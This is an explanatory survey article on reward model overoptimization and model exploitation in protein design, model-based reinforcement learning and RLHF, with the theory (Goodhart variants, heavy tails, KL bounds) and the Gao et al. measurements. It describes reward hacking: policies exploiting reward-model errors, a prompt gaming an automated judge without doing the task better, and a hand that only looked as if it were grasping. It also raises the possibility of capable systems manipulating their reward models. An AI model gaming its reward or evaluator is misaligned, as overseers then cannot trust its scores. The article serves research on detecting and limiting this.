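# Reward model overoptimization and model exploitation in offline model-based optimization

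## Optimizing against a learned model of the goal

Reward model overoptimization is a failure that occurs when developers train an AI system against a learned estimate of what people want. The estimate comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score outputs. As developers train the system towards higher scores, its outputs usually improve at first, but past some point their real quality falls while the score keeps rising.

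Researchers in other fields face the same problem. In offline model-based optimization, they search for the best input to an unknown function, such as the amino-acid sequence of the brightest protein, using only a fixed dataset and models fitted to it. In model-based reinforcement learning, they train a controller inside a learned simulator of its environment. In these fields, when the optimizer gets a high predicted score by exploiting the model's errors, the problem is commonly called model exploitation.

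Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues (2022), in *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design*, fitted a neural network to the measured brightness of about 32,000 variants of a green fluorescent protein (GFP), then searched for distant variants that the network predicted would glow. The network explained 90% of the variation in brightness among held-out variants, but it was wrong about eleven of the twelve designs with 48 mutations that the team tested. Kudla and Plech (2022), in *Lighting up protein design*, point out that even one success is an achievement, since a few mutations are usually enough to spoil a protein.

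Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained a controller to dodge fireballs in a video game. The training took place entirely inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. In one configuration, the controller survived 2,086 time steps on average in the imitation but 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than the 210 achieved by acting at random. In early runs, the controller had found ways of moving that extinguished the imitation's fireballs.

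*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained chatbots against reward models that had learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. About 8% of the answers in that data contained lists, but after training, roughly half of the chatbot's answers did. In some runs, the training score kept improving while scores from a larger reward model, held out for evaluation, kept falling. The pattern is the same as with the bacteria, but the evidence is weaker because the larger reward model is also learned, whereas a colony that stays dark is a direct measurement.

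### The common structure

All three cases involve an unknown true objective $f$, which gives every candidate $x$ its real value $f(x)$ and which nobody can query freely. There is a dataset $\mathcal{D} = \{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$ of candidates with some record of their value. There is a learned objective $\hat f$, fitted to $\mathcal{D}$. And there is an optimizer, which returns

$$\hat x = \arg\max_x \hat f(x).$$

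The optimizer works with $\hat f(\hat x)$, while the user has to live with $f(\hat x)$.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe the standard procedure for designs. Start from some design $x_0$, compute the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, take a small step that way, and repeat:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x \hat f(x_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Nobody measures anything along the way, which is what "offline" means. An online optimizer could spend some of its budget on the candidates about which the model is least certain and correct the model with the results. Offline, an uncertain candidate is just a risk.

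A controller's *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a chatbot's policy might be to answer a request for a colour with "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40% of the time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the network usually predicts the next state of the world, and the learned objective is derived from those predictions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), from Google Research, uses $V_\pi(M)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in the real world $M$, and $V_\pi(\hat M)$ for its predicted value in the learned simulator $\hat M$. These take the places of $f$ and $\hat f$.

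In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used in the chatbot case, the candidate is again a policy. By convention, $x$ now stands for the prompt and $y$ for the response, and the reward model $r(x, y)$ scores the pair.

| | Offline design | Model-based reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer chooses | A design, such as a protein sequence | A policy for a controller | A policy for a language model |
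| True objective | The property as a laboratory would measure it | Total reward in the real environment | How well the responses serve what people want |
| Dataset | Designs with measured scores | Recorded states, actions and next states | Pairs of responses with a human choice between them |
| Learned model | Surrogate model, which predicts the score | Dynamics model, which predicts the next state | Reward model, which scores a response |
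| Typical optimizer | Gradient ascent or evolutionary search | Planning or policy training inside the model | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling |
| Names for the failure | Objective hacking, reward hacking | Model exploitation, simulator exploitation, reality gap | Reward overoptimization, reward hacking, reward gaming |

Kim and colleagues use the term "objective hacking". *Dream-MPC* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, says model exploitation occurs when policies use inaccuracies in the dynamics model, so that predicted returns are high but real performance may be poor. It also reports a task on which predicted and actual returns stayed close, so the method risks exploitation but does not always lead to it. "Reward hacking" is the loosest of these terms, because many researchers also use it for faults in hand-written reward functions.

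The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that overoptimization was first recorded in RLHF. Descriptions of much the same problem in the other two fields predate the best-known measurements in language models, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) explained that an agent will find a policy that looks good under the learned model and fails outside it. *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* (2019) warned that directly optimizing a predictive model can produce proteins that will not even fold.

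An operational test for overoptimization comes from Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its average score under the learned objective. Overoptimization shows itself between steps $t$ and $t+1$ of training when

$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat J(\pi_t) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t).$$

Model exploitation is a broader concept than overoptimization because it includes cases where the true objective does not fall. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary. The system's precision at finding defects, its actual task, did not change.

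### Learning from scores and from comparisons

Where the dataset holds numerical scores, researchers usually fit the model by regression. They choose the parameters $\phi$ that minimize the average squared error

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat f_\phi(x_i) - y_i\right)^2.$$

If the model predicts a brightness of 3.5 and the measured brightness is 4.0, the squared error adds 0.25 to the sum. Dynamics models often learn in much the same way, but they predict the next state instead of the score.

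The sum runs only over the dataset. *Overconfident Oracles* (Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used GFP dataset of 51,715 sequences. These are 237 amino acids long and differ from the natural protein by 3.7 edits on average. There are about $10^{308}$ possible sequences of that length, and for nearly all of them the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

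RLHF datasets mostly hold comparisons. A rater sees two responses to a prompt $x$ and picks the better one, $y^+$, over the worse one, $y^-$. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$ and that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

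Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then looks for the reward model under which the raters' actual choices were most probable, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)\Big].$$

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other response, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. If the preferred response scores 5 points higher, the loss is less than 0.01, so further training on that pair changes the model very little.

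The loss depends only on the difference between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. A single score is therefore meaningful only relative to the model's other scores for that prompt. Gao and colleagues shift every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, since taking the median or minimum of several models' scores wouldn't make sense without it.

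Some reward models learn by regression or classification from ratings of single responses for toxicity or factual accuracy. Neither loss contains a term for responses or designs outside the dataset, which matters more here than the form of the data.

### Moving away from the starting point

RLHF begins with a *reference policy*, typically a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The distance that training then covers is usually given as a *KL divergence*. For one prompt it is

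$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

in units called nats when the logarithm is natural. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers with equal probability and the new policy always gives the first. The divergence is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. Two identical policies are zero nats apart.

Developers commonly put this distance into the training objective as a price:

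$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it go wherever the reward model gives high scores.

*Best-of-n sampling* leaves the language model unchanged. With $n = 16$, the system draws sixteen answers from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$ nats, or 1.8 nats for sixteen answers and 5.9 for a thousand. It can return only answers that the reference policy produced, though with enough draws those include rare ones.

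Either way, the optimizer soon gives the reward model inputs unlike those it was trained on, a mismatch called *distribution shift*. The jump in list-formatted answers from 8% to about half is an example. This shift can happen without any change in the outside world. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error "decision-dependent" because optimizing determines where the reward model must extrapolate. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) adds that the policy keeps changing during training while the reward model usually stays fixed, so the mismatch tends to grow.

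Researchers can look for such problems by training an *ensemble*, a set of models for the same task, and comparing their outputs. If four reward models score a response at about 2 and a fifth scores it at −1, the training data probably don't establish the correct score for that response.

### Three faults that look alike

An optimized system can disappoint because people wrote down the wrong objective. The labels then don't reflect what people wanted, so optimizing even a perfect model of them would give the wrong result. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to look as though it was grasping a ball. More labels from raters with the same view of the hand would not have helped. Gao and colleagues exclude this problem from their experiments by design, because a large "gold" reward model both supplies the labels and counts as the truth.

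A model may also fit its data badly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size they tried did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Developers can detect this by testing the model on held-out data, and they can often fix it with more data or a larger model.

In all three fields, overoptimization and model exploitation mostly involve a model that fits its data well but fails on the inputs the optimizer reaches. Held-out data from the same source don't reveal this failure, because they contain the same kinds of input as the training data. The GFP network passed its check on variants with about four mutations, but the search then used it on variants with 48. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models of each size that differed only in their random seeds. On held-out summary comparisons, the largest ones had an average accuracy of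 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one model picked the best of several summaries, models with a different pretraining seed rated its picks markedly lower than it did. Surana and colleagues also varied the seed in protein design, retraining one standard GFP scoring model with five seeds and using each version to rank twelve design methods. Three different methods came first, depending on the seed.

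A dataset can leave out the outcome that matters most. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained walking policies inside simulators learned from recordings that contained no falls. At most 0.2% of 512 episodes in the learned simulators ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a conventional physics model. In the learned simulators, the policies' states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of a policy that could walk.

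A bad fit is not always easy to distinguish from a failure beyond the data. A reward model that agrees with raters 71% of the time fits much less tightly than the GFP network did, and some of the remaining error may be disagreement among the raters. Wahi points out that a scorer can already be badly wrong about outputs that the reference policy produces, so a small move away from that policy is enough to exploit it. The size of the errors is also a poor guide to the harm they cause. A scorer that rates every output too high by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. Errors cause harm when they fall on outputs that the optimizer can reach and that the scorer ranks above better ones.

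## Why an optimizer finds the model's errors

An optimizer can return an overrated candidate for two reasons. First, scores contain random error, so the candidate with the highest score is probably one whose error happened to be positive. This usually makes the true gain from optimization smaller than predicted. Second, the search can extrapolate to inputs unlike the data, where the model's predictions no longer match the true values. Optimization can then make the true value worse.

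### Selection on noise

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten options, the expected disappointment is 1.54.

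Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that it can never be negative when the estimates are unbiased. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}.$$

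The first step holds because $i'$ is worth at least as much as $i^*$, and the second because $i^*$ has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left averages zero or more.

The effect is weaker when the options are easy to tell apart. With true values one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best of the three options 73% of the time. The original article reported 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced to a fault in their simulation. Errors that the options share also cause less disappointment.

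Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of a high score is real. Write $V$ for a candidate's true score, $X$ for the error and $U = V + X$ for the proxy score. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normal, then

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[V] - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

When the true score and the noise are independent and standard normal, the expected true score is half the proxy score, so a proxy score of 3 implies an expected true score of 1.5. On average, the best of 10 draws by proxy score has a proxy score of about 2.2 and a true score of about 1.1. These rise to 4.6 and 2.3 for the best of 1,000, and to 6.9 and 3.4 for the best of a million. The gap between the two scores widens with more draws, but the expected true score keeps rising. Selecting directly on the true score would give about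 3.2 from 1,000 draws, so the noise reduces the gain from searching.

Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall in their experiments. They concluded that either the noise broke the formula's assumptions or something other than noise caused the fall. For independent errors with any distribution, there is a weaker guarantee that the candidates scoring above a given threshold are, on average, no worse than the whole pool. This is because a better candidate is always at least as likely to score above the threshold as a worse one.

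Smith and Winkler treat each estimate as noisy evidence and combine it with a prior expectation, as the formula does. If every score is equally noisy, this corrects the forecast but leaves the choice unchanged. If the noise varies, the choice can change too. With true scores still standard normal, a score of 3 with an error variance of 1 gives an expected true score of 1.5, while a score of 2.5 with an error variance of 0.25 gives 2.0. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this kind of error from noise the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayes' rule deals with it. Ben-Haim is less optimistic because the calculation requires probability distributions for the true values and the errors, which must first be obtained.

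There is recent evidence that selection on noise describes part of what happens in RLHF. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, modelled the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. They proved that a policy trained on $M$ comparisons, with a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the reference policy, can gain no more than

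$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the data carry no information about the quality of any others. If $p = 1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises that ceiling by only about 24%. Aouad and colleagues then trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, and a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The formula levels off and doesn't turn down, however, so it describes how much optimization can gain and not how much it can destroy.

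### Extrapolation

Suppose the true function is $f(x) = 4x - x^2$, and the data are exact measurements at points spread evenly between 0 and 1. Someone fits a straight line by least squares and gets $\hat f(x) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 3x$, or about $0.17 + 3x$. Its error is

$$\hat f(x) - f(x) = x^2 - x + \tfrac{1}{6},$$

which is at most 1/6 in size anywhere on the data. The line explains 99% of the variation there, and held-out points from the same range would confirm that it is a good model. Outside the range, the error grows with the square of $x$:

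| $x$ | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 3 |
| 4 | 12.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.17 | −5 |

The line has a slope of 3 everywhere, so gradient ascent moves to the right at every step. The true value rises until $x = 2$ and then falls, but the predicted values don't show this turning point. The measurements contain no noise, so the error isn't due to chance. More measurements between 0 and 1 wouldn't help, since they would produce the same line, but a single measurement at $x = 4$ would reveal the error.

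A model of the right form can still miss the downturn if the data barely constrain the model there. A quadratic, unlike the straight line, would recover the function perfectly from exact data, but real data are noisy. Suppose there are 100 measurements, each with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The fitted quadratic then has a standard error of about 0.15 at $x = 1$ and about 13.5 at $x = 5$, and about one time in fifteen it would bend upwards.

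Gao and colleagues describe a similar case in RLHF. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length without limit. Training against it then produces answers well past the point where extra words help. They had seen optimized policies give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Both mechanisms are forms of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants.

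Selection on noise is *regressional* Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable, because any inexact measure diverges from the goal among the highest scores.

Extrapolation is *extremal* Goodhart, which they divide into two kinds. In one, the model is too simple, like the straight line above or a low-degree polynomial chosen because the higher terms are small in the observed region. In the other, the relationship itself changes outside that region. An instrument may measure wind speed correctly up to its design limit and read too low beyond it. *Embedded Agency* likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the change can be sudden.

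*Causal* Goodhart occurs when acting on a measure breaks its connection to the goal. For example, a teacher who alters the grades doesn't improve what the pupils have learned. Gao and colleagues suggest that a reward model may learn to reward length because informative answers tend to be long. Training would then lengthen the answers without making them more informative. They expect this effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

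*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

Only adversarial Goodhart requires an adaptive opponent. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection by score, and causal Goodhart requires only an intervention by the person using the measure. Gradient ascent on a straight line reaches $x = 5$ without having goals or a model of the person who fitted the line. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true score mainly to extremal Goodhart. They did not expect adversarial effects from their policies, which were GPT-3 models of up to 6 billion parameters, but thought that more capable systems might actively manipulate a reward model, in which case the trends they had measured would no longer hold.

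### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result about noise assumed normally distributed errors, which are very rarely extreme. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability $\bar F(x)$ of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every $a > 0$, $\bar F(x)/e^{-ax}$ grows without bound as $x$ increases.

A standard normal variable exceeds 10 less than once in $10^{23}$ draws, while a variable with tail probability $\bar F(x) = 1/x^3$ exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws.

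El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how a proxy's errors affect simple selection. They took a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and added independent error to get the proxy score. With exponential errors, raising the score threshold improved the average goal at first and then had no further effect. With power-law errors, the average goal rose and then fell back to its value without selection, even though the proxy's overall correlation with the goal was above 0.9999. At extreme thresholds, nearly every candidate that passes does so because of an enormous error, which is independent of its quality.

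*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows in its central theorem that a KL penalty may not protect against such errors. If the proxy reward under the reference policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

The proof builds such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of responses scoring above it to $c/t$, leaving the policy otherwise unchanged. These responses score at least $t$, so they contribute at least $c$ to the average. The KL divergence is at most about

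$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, while the contribution stays at least $c$.

Suppose again that $\bar F(x) = 1/x^3$. Responses scoring above 1,000 occur once in a billion draws, and their average score is 1,500. A policy that produces them 1% of the time gains about 15 points of average reward at a divergence of 0.15 nats. If it instead produces responses scoring above a million, once in every 100,000 draws, the gain is still about 15 points but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the reward were standard normal, raising its average by 15 points would require a divergence of at least 112.5 nats.

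None of this has to increase true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can change its average only slightly. The policy behaves almost exactly as before, apart from rare responses with extremely high proxy scores. They call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although true reward ends up roughly where it started. The argument holds even if the error depends on the true reward, but it assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it usually does in RLHF.

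Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trace the weakness to the fact that KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a huge change in the probability of a very rare event barely affects it. Rényi divergence averages a power of the ratio instead. At order 2, the two policies above are 11.5 and 18.4 nats from the reference, so the more extreme one gets a larger penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the reward for a family of heavy tails lighter than this power law.

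The theorem shows that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow, which could leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value, because a policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed but unbounded, then weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit.

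### Whether reward models meet the condition

The practical question is whether a reward model's scores behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that an optimizer can reach. No reward model can have heavy tails in the strict sense, because there are finitely many texts of a given length, so their scores have a maximum.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked approximately normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. Kwa and colleagues also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring one they found was only about 2 points above average, and the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would add about 0.02 to the average reward at a divergence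 of 13 nats, a much worse trade-off than the theorem's. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out a heavy tail elsewhere.

Later evidence mostly agrees. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a newer 8-billion-parameter reward model on partial solutions to competition mathematics problems. The score distributions were lopsided and had several peaks, but the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found a long right tail when reward models scored single tokens. This is weaker evidence for the theorem's condition because a skewed distribution need not be heavy-tailed, and the theorem concerns texts weighted by how often the policy generates them. All such estimates are uncertain because they infer a tail's shape from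 its few most extreme points. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for catching false positives.

### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization, which the positive result of Kwa and colleagues would seem to rule out if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of true quality. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails while the open models did not.

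Dependence between the true score and the error is not enough to make the expected true score rise and then fall as the proxy score increases. If the true score and the error are jointly normal, the expected true score is a linear function of the proxy score, whatever their correlation. The relationship between true score and error has to change as scores get higher. In the $4x - x^2$ example it does, because the error grows fastest where the true value is falling.

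The relationship between score and correctness can also change even when the responses stay familiar. Suppose correct and incorrect answers are equally common and both have normally distributed scores. Correct answers have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Two thirds of the answers scoring 2 are correct, but fewer than 2% of those scoring 5 are. The highest-scoring answer in a large sample would therefore usually be wrong, even though correct answers score higher on average and neither distribution has heavy tails.

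*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found signs of this pattern in several highly ranked reward models. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often had larger variance. Accuracy from best-of-n sampling often levelled off or declined as $n$ grew, while the chance that the sample contained at least one correct answer kept rising.

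Errors that depend on the true score can also do more harm than independent ones, which at worst return the true score to its starting average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but has a heavier tail for worse candidates. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then drives the true score down without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which large errors tend to occur where the true score is low, and optimizing the proxy pushes the true score to its minimum. In that example, the true score falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so someone who checked only the tails would misjudge the danger.

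## Overoptimization measured in language models

Researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI encountered overoptimization several times before anyone measured it systematically. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, froze trained reward models and used them to train new game-playing agents. In three of nine games, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the game score collapsed. The problem persisted only when the feedback was frozen. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained summarizers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The fault lay at least partly in the labels, since raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, perhaps because they took copying as a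 quick sign of accuracy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, came closest to a measurement. They optimized summarizers to different degrees against one reward model and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made people like them less, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices.

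### An experiment with a gold reward model

Fitting a curve to this rise and fall takes many measurements, and each one needs many human judgements. To avoid collecting them, Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. This gold model came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions.

The team first had a GPT-3 policy, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, generate pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons. The team held out 10% for validation and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the proxy and gold scores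 throughout. They scaled the gold scores to a variance of one, so a gain of 1 means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one ranked highest by a 12-million-parameter proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the highest-ranked was a confused description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores for single questions vary erratically, and smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

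### The two curves

Gao and colleagues expressed the gold score as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. They found that these formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad \text{for best-of-}n,$$

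$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods and between reward models. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the initial improvement and $\beta$ describes the damage that accumulates with distance. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of a KL penalty.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which reaches zero at

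$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The whole gain is gone at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ as an illustration. The peak is then at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, and the gain there is 1. By the KL formula given earlier for best-of-n, it takes roughly 150 samples to get there:

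| Samples $n$ | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n achieves 90% of the largest possible gain with sixteen samples per prompt. Achieving the full gain takes about nine times as many samples, and the gain disappears completely only at about 24 million.

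The KL figures in the table are upper bounds, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimator. The difference matters when the reference policy often gives the same answer. If it already gives its highest-scoring answer half the time, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

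For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

The gain returns to zero at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the distance of the peak and 7.4 times its KL divergence. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55 nats. The decline is more gradual than for best-of-n. At twice the peak's distance, the gain is zero under the best-of-n formula but still 61% of its peak value under the formula for reinforcement learning.

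Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the new results followed the predicted curve. The formula for reinforcement learning also extrapolated well from low divergences to high ones, but this is weaker evidence because they chose it after seeing the high-divergence results.

The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, because its slope there is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ fixes this, but the new curve extrapolated much worse. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores, although these grew roughly in proportion to $d$. The formulas are therefore empirical, and no theory yet explains why one method produces a parabola and the other a curve with a logarithmic term.

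In Gao and colleagues' interpretation, selection on noise lowers $\alpha$ and extrapolation accounts for most of $\beta$. Leo Gao posted a summary online as leogao, and a reader doubted that the two effects separate so neatly. The reply defended the separation for simple independent noise but conceded that the rest is "a bit blurry".

### What changes the height and position of the peak

Larger reward models were harder to overoptimize. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, $\beta$ fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fit every size. A modest fall in $\beta$ then changes the peak substantially, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from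 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, once the proxy had more than the roughly 2,000 comparisons it needed to beat chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did much better. Larger reward models did not need substantially less data to pass the threshold, although the paper notes that other internal results contradict this. Neither $\alpha$ nor $\beta$ followed a clean trend as the dataset grew.

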